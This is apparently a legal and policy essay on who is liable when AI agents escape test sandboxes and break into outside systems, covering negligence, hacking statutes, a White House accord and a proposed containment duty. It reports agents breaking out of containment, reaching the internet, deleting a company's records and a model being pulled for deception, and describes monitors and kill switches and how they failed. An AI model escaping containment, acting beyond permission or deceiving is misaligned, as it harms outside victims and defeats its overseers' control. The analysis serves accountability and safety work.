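Hugging Face's losses were mostly staff time, specialists' fees and the work of rebuilding machines. The hypothetical haulier's £30,000 investigation is the same sort of loss. A developer would argue that the rule against recovering purely financial losses applies to both, because neither resulted from injury or physical damage. The company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted has a better claim, but courts have disagreed about whether lost data counts as damaged property. The rule has exceptions, particularly where the parties had a special relationship, but a haulier that had never heard of the developer would find that difficult to show. If an agent shut down a hospital's equipment and injured patients, the rule would not bar the patients' claims. Negligence law therefore covers the disasters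 people fear better than it covers the break-ins that have happened so far.

If the operator had accepted a company's terms, the company may be able to sue for breach of contract, which does not require proof of carelessness and which the economic loss rule does not bar. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, suggests that breach of a platform's terms may be the most immediate claim when an agent misuses the platform, and reports that GitHub confirmed a breach of its terms in the AISI case.

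### Why an agent is not an employee

If courts treated an AI agent like an employee, victims would not need to prove that an engineer was careless. Under the doctrine of vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. In *Carroll Towing*, the Second Circuit held the company that had chartered the tug liable for the carelessness of its harbourmaster, who had helped to adjust the ropes. He had no exact instructions and used his own judgment, so an agent's freedom to choose its own steps is not the obstacle to applying the doctrine to AI.

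Vicarious liability is hard to apply to AI models because it passes a wrong from one legal person to another. If an employee breaks into a computer, the employee commits a wrong and the employer is liable for it. A model is not a legal person, owes nobody a duty of care and has no intent that a court would recognise, so there is no wrong to pass on. AFP quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, as saying that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an agent very differently "at least for now". Tokson told AFP that courts have never had to deal with intent formed by something that is not human, and are probably not ready to.

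The doctrine still applies to the humans involved. If an OpenAI engineer carelessly left a route open, OpenAI is liable for the engineer's carelessness. The doctrine applies less readily to an evaluation partner, because companies are not usually liable for the carelessness of independent contractors. Anthropic could therefore argue that it is not liable for Irregular's mistakes, and a victim would want evidence that Anthropic's staff had also been careless.

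In California civil cases, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not plead that the system caused the harm autonomously (*Civil Code section 1714.46*). This rules out the defence that the AI acted without instructions from anyone at the company. The provision came from a bill called AB 316 and is in the Code from January 2026. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, announced the signing in October 2025.

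AB 316 was mostly preventive. The Senate Rules Committee's analysis found no defendant who had won with the argument the bill bars. It cited a failed attempt by Air Canada, whose website chatbot had promised a passenger a discount that the airline would not honour. Air Canada told a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 812 dollars. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared it would exclude all evidence of how an AI system had behaved.

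The final text meets much of that objection by still letting defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. OpenAI could not defend itself in California by arguing that its agents had acted on their own, but it could argue that no careful developer would have expected them to find the flaw. A jury might hear much the same evidence under either argument. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the provision "narrow but targeted", which seems right, because the victim must still prove carelessness and AB 316 does not attribute the agent's acts to the company.

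### The US hacking statute

The actions of OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face look like an ordinary violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA, 18 U.S.C. § 1030), the main federal hacking statute. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* concludes that the CFAA would probably prohibit a human from doing the same things, including using stolen credentials and retrieving data. The statute also applies to companies, because its definition of "person" includes corporations. But to prove a company's intent, a prosecutor would normally have to prove the intent of people who work for it.

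Most of the relevant offences require someone to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Section 1030(a)(2) applies if the person thereby obtains information, and section 1030(a)(5)(B) applies if the person "recklessly causes damage" as a result. For the lesser offence in section 1030(a)(5)(C), the prosecutor need prove only that the intentional access resulted in damage and loss. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) does not require access, but it applies only to someone who knowingly sends a program or command and intends the damage.

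Cohen and colleagues think the recklessness provision could apply to developers. They write that a prosecutor or a victim could call it reckless to take a highly capable model, tell it to exploit software, disable its safeguards and leave it even a restricted route to the internet. That may well be reckless, but under section 1030(a)(5)(B) recklessness is enough only for the damage element. The prosecutor must first show that the developer intentionally accessed the victim's computer, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

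The same difficulty affects the precedent that seems closest. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer, to show how poor their security was. To avoid overloading machines, the program checked whether each one already held a copy. Morris worried that administrators would fake a "yes" to keep it out, so he had it copy itself anyway on every seventh "yes". He badly underestimated how often the program would check each machine. Computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres, and dealing with the program cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000. A friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late.

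Morris argued that he never meant his self-spreading program to do any damage, but the Second Circuit upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991) because the statute then required intent only for the access, not the damage. Cohen and colleagues cite the case because the program did its damage without further direction from its author, as an agent might. But Morris designed it to break into other people's computers by guessing passwords and exploiting holes in email software, and only the scale of its spread surprised him. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, meant their agents to attack test targets and did not intend them to enter outsiders' systems.

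Developers could cite part of the judgment in their defence. In 1986 Congress changed the mental requirement for some of these offences from "knowingly" to "intentionally", and the court cited a Senate report explaining that lawmakers wanted to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. Access through a network connection that a developer forgot about fits that description well.

Other cases that apply the statute to automated access have the same limit, because the defendants meant to access the systems involved. Cohen and colleagues point to *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, in which a court in 2021 allowed a claim over a remote software update that had caused unintended damage in a car. Wu (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal court barred Perplexity, an AI company, from using its browser agent to help Amazon's customers shop on its site. Kerr (2026) notes in *AI Agents and the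 CFAA* that this was only a preliminary injunction, and that the appeal court heard argument in June. The case may help to settle when an agent has permission to access a system, but it is unlikely to help a victim whose system the developer never intended the agent to access.

Former prosecutors disagree about how broadly the statute applies. Michael Zweiback, who once led a cybercrime section in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was reckless in testing its agents. Kiran Raj, a former senior official there, said it would be "a pretty big stretch" to claim that the companies had intended any of this, and hard to attribute an agent's intentions to them. Calo told AFP that a company would have to be at least reckless, but he then described a company that was "substantially certain" the crime would occur and went ahead anyway.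 That is a stricter test than recklessness usually requires, and closer to intent. The warnings OpenAI's staff had from May onwards might show that the company knew an incident was possible, but they fall far short of showing that it was practically certain of a break-in.

An executive order of June 2, 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to access computers illegally. Cohen and colleagues think this increases the risk for companies that test agents with fewer safeguards, and advise them to record each safeguard they decide to remove and why. The order may well affect which cases prosecutors choose, but it cannot remove the CFAA's requirement that the access be intentional.

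The civil action in section 1030(g) matters more to victims than prosecution. Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation may sue, and the U.S. Code defines loss to include the cost of responding to an attack, assessing the damage and restoring data. The economic loss rule may prevent victims from recovering these costs through a negligence claim. Victims usually qualify to sue under section 1030(g) by showing losses of at least $5,000 within a year, which Hugging Face could presumably do.

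But the victim must first prove a violation, which requires showing intentional access. Section 1030(g) also bars claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software, so a victim cannot use it to sue a developer for building a model or a sandbox carelessly. A company in Hugging Face's position could have no remedy under either body of law. It could prove carelessness but be unable to recover its costs in negligence, and fail to prove the intent required by the statute that does cover them.

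### The Computer Misuse Act compared

Britain's law has a similar gap. Section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access that the person knows is unauthorised. The intent need not concern any particular computer, so a person who sets an agent to break into whatever it can find is guilty. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair computers. Recklessness about the impairment is enough, but the defendant must still know that the act is unauthorised.

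The Act requires that a "person" commit the offence, but under section 3 doing an act includes "causing an act to be done", so a prosecutor could charge the company that set the model running. The company's ignorance is a more serious obstacle. In the haulier's case, the developer and its partner both believed that the agent was attacking a simulated network, so neither knew of any unauthorised act. Being abroad would not protect an American developer, since the Act can apply when the target computer is in Britain. The Act gives victims no civil action comparable to section 1030(g), so the haulier would have to rely on other law for compensation.

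| Offence | What the prosecutor must prove about the access or act | What the prosecutor must prove about the harm | Usual maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA (a)(2) | Intentional unauthorised access | Defendant obtained information | 1 year, or 5 if aggravated |
| CFAA (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sending a program or command | Intentional damage | 10 years |
| CFAA (a)(5)(B) | Intentional unauthorised access | Reckless damage | 5 years |
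| CFAA (a)(5)(C) | Intentional unauthorised access | Damage and loss | 1 year |
| UK section 1 | Intent to secure access known to be unauthorised | Nothing | 2 years |
| UK section 3 | Act known to be unauthorised | Intent or recklessness about impairing a computer | 10 years |
| UK section 3ZA | Act known to be unauthorised | Serious damage, or a significant risk of it, with intent or recklessness | 14 years, or life in the gravest cases |

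A developer can also acquire the necessary knowledge during a test. If its staff discover that an agent is inside a stranger's network and let it continue, they can no longer say they thought the network was simulated, and prosecutors in either country would have a much stronger case. This gives a cautious company some reason not to monitor its tests closely, because monitoring creates evidence of what the staff knew. But monitoring also makes it easier to stop an agent early and to show reasonable care in a negligence case, so a company that doesn't monitor is safer from prosecution but more exposed to a claim like the one that left the *Anna C*'s owner bearing a third of the loss from its sinking.

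## The case against a new legal duty

### Powers the government already has

President Donald Trump's main objection to new AI rules is that the government does not need them. On September 14, 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development, he posted that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports that it was unclear which rules he meant. But his administration has shown that it can act quickly without a new statute. By June 12 it had cited national security to block Anthropic from releasing Mythos to foreigners, and it lifted the ban on June 30, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The White House later directed AI firms to secure their systems after Anthropic disclosed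 that Claude had acted on outside websites, including US government sites, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026).

A ban on releasing a model to foreigners would not have prevented most of the 2026 break-ins, which happened while developers were testing or training their models. Such orders also depend on officials choosing to act and do not compensate anyone.

A better version of the argument relies on the courts. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices could be used to hold AI companies to account. He praised the common law for adapting old principles of liability to new situations (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). A judge deciding a case about a runaway agent would have the facts of a real incident,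 whereas a legislature has to guess what agents will be doing in several years. If the guess is wrong, the rule binds everyone until the legislature amends it.

Still, Ohm told the senators that the need to prove intent could limit the hacking laws, and he urged them to adopt strict liability for AI developers. The economic loss rule may also stop a victim like Hugging Face from recovering its costs in negligence. An opponent of new law could concede these limits and answer that the uncompensated losses have been small so far. That is true, but it is an argument for waiting, and its strength depends on the next incident also being small.

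Vice President JD Vance was suspicious for a different reason, telling reporters that frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt to him a bit like a Trojan horse. He did not explain the danger, but a common version of this worry is that large companies can absorb compliance costs that would put smaller rivals out of business. Limiting the duty to frontier developers, rather than imposing it on everyone who runs an agent, would largely avoid that problem.

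### Competition with China

Trump also thinks new restrictions would give China an advantage. He wrote that whoever wins in AI wins overall. MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’* quotes his warning not to "kill the Golden Goose", his term for an industry he expects to matter more to the economy than oil or gold. At the September 30 hearing, Senator Rick Scott of Florida said that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life and that the United States had to stay competitive in AI. Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears about the technology but did not want to fall behind China.

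Containment takes money, time and computing power. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's stricter standards caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research, and that its expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. A Chinese developer not bound by American law could use that extra computing to improve its models.

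However, OpenAI took on these costs without any law requiring it to. A legal duty to take the same precautions would require little more of OpenAI than proof that it had taken them, and would mainly burden developers that do less. The competition argument is therefore weak against a duty that matches what the more careful companies already do, and much stronger against one that goes well beyond that, for example by making developers wait for a licence before each test.

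Competition among American companies also matters. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams inside them, in places such as Iowa. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), he questioned whether the safety gain would justify that burden for a company acting alone. A rule that applied to every company would at least remove the disadvantage of going first. But the burden was evidently bearable without one, since Anthropic then began restricting its newest models' internet access in October, and OpenAI announced two weeks later that it was training its frontier models offline.

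Some of the people the competitiveness argument is meant to protect reject it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and asked the government to help with international coordination (AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026)). John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the more consequential threats without harming the country's ability to stay ahead. But Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that Trump had suggested he would not sign a bill setting new rules.

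The senators consider only the burden on the developer. Hugging Face is an AI company too, and it spent days in July rebuilding machines instead of improving its products. If more capable agents break into more companies, the country loses some of the advantage it gained by not slowing its developers down.

### What companies did without a legal duty

A third argument is that developers already have good reasons to fix containment and can do it faster than legislators can write rules. A break-in embarrasses the company responsible, takes up its engineers' time and may delay its next model.

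Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in the month after it disclosed its first three incidents. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company resumed its cyber evaluations only after adding a classifier that detects when a model probes its test environment aggressively or unexpectedly gets online. The system then blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Automated monitors reviewed transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found no model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandbox software, though models had used several misconfigurations without compromising anything outside. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and said it was planning an independent review with METR.

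It also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to check before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and to have a monitor watch the run as it happens. These partners should also confirm that the task can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for other routes. Their prompts should state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that might be false.

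OpenAI's changes were more disruptive. In August it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold after that. On September 20 a research model exploited a misconfiguration and reached an outside chatbot. A monitor caught it and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

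OpenAI paused training again, until October 1, and then removed live internet access from frontier training. Its models now practise on stored copies of web pages. In November it introduced Control Room, a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Each time a research job needs output from a model, the software running the model first checks with Control Room that the job may continue. If Control Room fails, every request is refused. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) adds that any research job involving agents must now be linked to an approved safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the work is safe enough to run.

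Legislators have moved more slowly. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that several bills and drafts were circulating in Congress in early December, but lawmakers had not agreed on their core ideas. California had a law in force when the incidents happened, but KQED points out that it did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Its drafters had been thinking of deaths, injuries and catastrophes.

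The same record gives reasons to doubt that the companies' own incentives are enough. In the spring, Anthropic had already moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features. It concedes that this effort missed evaluations, particularly those run by third parties. Although the company had the motive, money and staff, nobody checked whether the test machines could reach the internet. A statute written in April might have missed evaluations too, but a requirement to check the connection before every test would have caught the problem. OpenAI's September escape came after the company had spent weeks hardening its systems. Its agents later probed the remaining services that connected its training environments to the outside and found vulnerabilities in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training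 AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Whether the new arrangements will hold is a technical question, but OpenAI carried out this search without any legal obligation to do so.

Commercial pressure also works better for some failures than for others. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without the user's permission. Altman described this as a normal business decision, because the model would not have been good for users (thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). Customers notice when an agent exceeds its instructions, and they can switch to a competitor. They have much less reason to care that an unreleased model broke into a stranger's server during a test, and they may not even know about it.

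Companies can also go back on their promises. In July, shortly before the incidents came to light, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments to stop development if a model's risks crossed certain red lines. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the evaluators called this "moving the goalposts". 민 (2026), in *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*, reports the institute's concern that when one company retreats, its competitors come under pressure to do the same.

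The institute wants stricter regulation, and its grades predate the autumn reforms. OpenAI has since paused twice, which is roughly what the weakened promises had covered. But it did so after public embarrassment and under political scrutiny, and it could reverse the decision on its own. It has said that its models will train offline only until better safeguards justify wider access, and it will decide when they do.

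### The White House accord

The government responded by asking companies for promises. On September 29, 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* gives most of the text. The first layer is a set of internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment and ensure the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The second is an internal team that checks that the controls work, and the third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them again. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

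Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House AI accord. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, nor did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in what each lab builds (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026)).

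Read literally, the first layer is a strict containment duty. Companies promise to "ensure" that their models do not hack anyone, whereas negligence law would require only reasonable care. The second and third layers would also have helped at Anthropic, where nobody had checked that the test environments were sealed. But the companies choose their own auditors, and the accord sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. None of the four layers requires a company to tell the public or a victim about a failure.

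It also creates no legal obligation. Trump described it as "morally binding", and Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut replied at the next day's hearing that companies could choose to stop being morally bound (Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The Future of Life Institute's findings suggest that his objection is realistic. It may be slightly overstated, because the Federal Trade Commission could argue that a company that advertises safeguards it does not have is deceiving its customers. But such a case would punish the false advertising rather than the break-in, and a company could avoid it by openly withdrawing the promise.

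The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The Biden-Harris Administration also said it would pursue bipartisan legislation when it announced an earlier set of promises in July 2023, in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. More than three years later, Congress was still working on the basics. Voluntary promises may be a useful way to test rules before they become law, but they also make it easier to delay legislation.

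### Whether a duty would discourage testing

The hardest objection for supporters of a duty to answer is that it might penalise the companies that test their models and report what goes wrong. Developers measure a model's hacking ability with its filters off, so the most informative tests are also among the most dangerous. If the law makes those tests expensive, companies may run fewer of them and know less about the models they release.

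Suppose a test costs a developer $100,000 and is worth $150,000 to it, mostly because the results help it design safeguards. The agent has a 1% chance of escaping and doing $10 million of damage. With no liability, the developer runs the test and outsiders bear an expected loss of $100,000. If the developer has to pay for the damage, the test costs it $200,000 on average, so it cancels. But if $20,000 of extra isolation would cut the chance of escape to 0.1%, the expected damage falls to $10,000 and the total cost to $130,000, so the developer adds the isolation and runs the test, which is the result a duty is meant to produce. If the isolation cost $60,000 instead, the total would be $170,000 and the developer would cancel, even if the public would have gained millions from knowing the result.

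Whether liability makes tests safer or just less frequent therefore depends largely on how difficult good containment is. For the tests that failed through an open connection, it would have taken very little effort. Containment is harder when a test needs the internet, as Anthropic accepts that some may, but such tests seem to be a minority. OpenAI says live internet access isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. For tests that do need access, Anthropic intends to work out with its partners whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its declared scope. A statute could make that ability a condition of online testing instead of banning such tests outright.

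The wording of a duty matters most for tests of containment itself. KQED describes a researcher who challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then found a way to reach the wider internet. If the law required containment to succeed, a test like this could put a company in breach while it was checking whether its containment worked. Companies would then have a reason not to run such tests. Anthropic now recommends running them under close human supervision with no internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox, and a well-drafted law would treat that as good practice.

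A legislature could avoid much of the problem by limiting the duty to containment. A developer would breach it by failing to isolate or monitor a test, but not by switching off the filters or discovering that its model is dangerous. Requiring tests would also help, because a company could not then reduce its legal exposure by testing less. At the September hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluator Apollo Research, recommended making evaluations compulsory during development and internal use.

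### Whether a duty would discourage disclosure

A duty to contain models would not by itself make developers more open about incidents. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records. If each discovery had brought a fine, its lawyers might reasonably have questioned the search. Chris Painter, METR's president, told the senators that companies should share more about incidents and about how well their safeguards work, so that others can learn from them, but companies would have less to share if a law deterred them from looking.

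However, companies have kept quiet without any such law. Google stayed silent about its model's intrusions, and OpenAI delayed disclosing the Medicare breach. Companies already have reasons for silence, including bad publicity and the possibility of an ordinary lawsuit. A new duty would add to those reasons, but it would not take companies from full candour to none.

Data-breach law offers a partial comparison, since a company that loses its customers' data also has to decide what to write down and whom to tell. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, estimated that American state laws requiring companies to notify people of breaches reduced the resulting identity theft by about 6%, which suggests that compulsory disclosure does some good, but not a great deal. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*,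 interviewed lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators about what happens after a breach. They found that lawyers worried about lawsuits often restricted what investigators wrote and who could read it, and sometimes asked for no written report at all. Opponents of a containment duty fear a similar response to it. Neither study measured whether the prospect of paying damages makes companies spend more on security, so supporters of liability can draw little from them on that question.

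Lawmakers could respond by giving credit for self-reporting, but the credit would have to be large. A company that thinks only about money will report a failure if

cost of reporting < chance of discovery × cost if discovered.

If the chance of discovery is 5% and a company caught hiding a failure would pay $20 million in all, staying silent costs it $1 million on average. A 30% discount for reporting would leave it paying $14 million, so it would say nothing. If the regulator waived the fine and the company paid only its victim's costs of, say, $500,000, reporting would be cheaper than staying silent. In break-ins like those of 2026, the victims' costs were probably modest, so a regulator could waive the fine and still require the company to compensate them. After a very damaging failure, compensation alone might exceed $1 million, and the company would then be tempted to hide the failure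 even if the fine were waived. Raising the penalty for concealment would help, as would making discovery more likely, for example through Hobbhahn's proposal that companies preserve their agents' written reasoning.

Regulators could also keep the reports confidential, as some aviation safety schemes do. That might lead to more reports, but somebody would still need to tell a haulage company that its payroll file had been copied if it hadn't noticed.

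## The case for a statutory duty of reasonable containment

A legislature could require developers to take reasonable steps to contain their models, much as many already require companies to take reasonable steps to secure personal data. A regulator could then act before anyone was harmed, and victims would depend less on old negligence rules. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, made a similar case to the Senate well before the 2026 incidents. It argued that courts can decide only the disputes in front of them and may respond slowly, which gives Congress an opportunity to act. The White House would rather rely on lawsuits, but *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt that current American law covers rogue agents.

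### How data-security duties work

The United States has no general federal statute on data security. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency, relies instead on a broad ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A company deceives its customers if it promises security it doesn't provide, but a practice can be unfair even if the company promised nothing. Congress defines a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it.

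In 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's network three times and stole the card details of more than 619,000 customers. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card details as readable text and allowed easily guessed passwords. Wyndham objected that the agency had never told companies which practices it expected. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the case go ahead. It held that the statute called for a cost-benefit analysis, similar to Hand's formula, and that this gave companies enough notice. The judges added that after the second break-in it should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham that it might lose in court. OpenAI would have similar trouble claiming a lack of notice for anything its agents did after late May, when its staff first saw them on the internet.

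An employee of LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, had installed a file-sharing program that exposed the personal details of about 9,300 people. The FTC ordered the company to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such data. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the order because it required LabMD to overhaul its security without specifying how. If the FTC later accused the company of disobeying, each side would bring an expert on what was reasonable, and the judge would end up managing LabMD's security.

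These decisions are compatible because *Wyndham* concerned a general statutory duty, while *LabMD* concerned an order to one company, which a court could enforce with penalties for contempt. A containment statute could therefore require "reasonable" measures, but a regulator ordering a particular developer to comply would have to name them. Florida may run into this difficulty in its attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Dickinson Wright, the attorney general wants a court to stop the company from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails". An order in those words would not specify what the guardrails had to do.

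The EU wrote its duty into legislation. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art, the cost, and the likelihood and severity of harm. It lists encryption and regular testing among the possible measures. Regulators can fine an organisation up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and victims can claim compensation.

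In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which hackers had published millions of people's data from Bulgaria's tax agency. The court held that a successful break-in does not by itself show that security was inadequate, but that the organisation bears the burden of proving its measures were appropriate. The same rule would help people harmed by AI agents a great deal, because the developer holds most of the evidence about its own tests.

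Ohio rewards companies for good security instead of requiring it. Under a 2018 law, a business has a defence to tort claims over a data breach if it maintained and complied with a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. One such framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. This "safe harbour" deals with much of the complaint about vagueness, because a company can learn in advance what will protect it. But it depends on a good framework, and none of comparable standing exists yet for containing AI models.

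### Why supporters do not want to wait for the courts

State courts have disagreed about whether the common law already requires companies to protect data. *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018) arose after thieves stole the personal and bank details of about 62,000 current and former employees of a Pittsburgh hospital group and used some of the data to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the employer owed its employees a duty of reasonable care because it had required them to provide the information and had stored it on computers connected to the internet. The court also let them seek purely financial losses, reasoning that this duty existed apart from any contract.

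Georgia's Supreme Court reached the opposite result a few months later in *Department of Labor v. McConnell* (2019). A state employee had accidentally emailed a spreadsheet with the names and Social Security numbers of more than 4,000 people to about 1,000 recipients. The court found that neither Georgia's statutes nor its case law created a duty to safeguard personal information. It also rejected the idea that everyone owes the whole world a duty to avoid creating unreasonable risks.

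Without a statute, the law on containment could develop in the same uneven way. If an agent broke into companies in Pittsburgh and Atlanta, its developer might be liable to only one of them. *Dittman* might not even protect the Pittsburgh company, because the hospital group's duty came from collecting its employees' data, and Hugging Face had entrusted nothing to OpenAI. But OpenAI itself started the agents that did the damage, while the hospital group had only failed to stop a thief.

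### Where the comparison breaks down

Data security protects the people whose information a company holds from intruders, while containment protects strangers from the company's own agent. This difference makes the FTC's existing power a weaker substitute for a new duty, because the agency must show substantial injury to consumers. It has treated small businesses as consumers in some cases, but a software platform that spent a week rebuilding its servers is much less like a consumer than a hotel guest with a stolen card number is. Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, is more optimistic. *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (Keith, 2026) reports that he told a panel in October that the ban on unfair and deceptive practices could apply to companies using AI, and that the legal focus would be on the company's conduct.

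A developer has far more control over its agent than a hacked company has over its attackers. The developer chooses the model, sets the task, and decides whether to connect the agent to other systems. It can also read what the agent writes and switch it off. This is a good reason to expect more from developers than data-security law expects from hacked companies.

But data-security standards draw on decades of experience with human attackers, whose methods change fairly gradually. An AI developer may have to contain a model that is much better at breaking out than any it has contained before, so last year's standard may not be enough. A hospital can also reduce its risk by deleting records it no longer needs, but a developer testing a model's hacking ability can't remove the ability it is trying to measure.

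Legislators could copy three parts of a containment duty from data-security law: the standard of reasonable care, the regulator's powers, and the rule that the company must prove its precautions were adequate. They would have to work out separately what precautions AI developers should take.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The AI Agent Accountability Act comes closest to a containment duty among current American bills. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced it in October 2026. MeriTalk reports that the bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking.

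The provision asks whether the developer knew what its agent could do, not whether it knew of a particular break-in. By contrast, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a prosecutor must usually show that someone meant to access the victim's computer. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's equivalent statute, and Dickinson Wright sees much the same obstacle there. Under the bill, it would be enough that OpenAI knew its agents could hack, which it plainly did, since it was running the exercises to find out how well they could do it. Because the bill also covers a developer that "had reason to know", a developer could not protect itself by not testing.

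The bill's sponsors would do well to state in the text that safeguards include network isolation and live monitoring as well as the filters that block dangerous requests. A developer could then switch off the filters for a hacking test as long as it strengthened the other safeguards. A definition limited to filters makes much less sense, because the developer would risk prosecution every time it switched them off for such a test.

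Hawley has also described the standard of fault in different ways. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes an op-ed in which he wrote that corporations would be liable when they design agents "in a reckless fashion". Recklessness normally means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway, while a failure to use reasonable safeguards sounds like ordinary negligence. In the tests that Irregular built for Anthropic, neither company had noticed that the machines were online. That was probably careless but would be hard to call reckless, so liability could depend on which standard the law uses.

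The lower standard is easier to defend for damages than for prison. Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to "face prison time" for the damage their products do. American law sometimes punishes carelessness, such as negligent pollution of a river in breach of the Clean Water Act, but the panellists in Keith's report warned against assuming criminal intent whenever an agent breaks the law. An engineer who might go to prison for missing a network check would also have a strong reason not to report the mistake. Congress could avoid most of these problems by making developers pay damages when their safeguards are unreasonable and limiting criminal penalties to recklessness.

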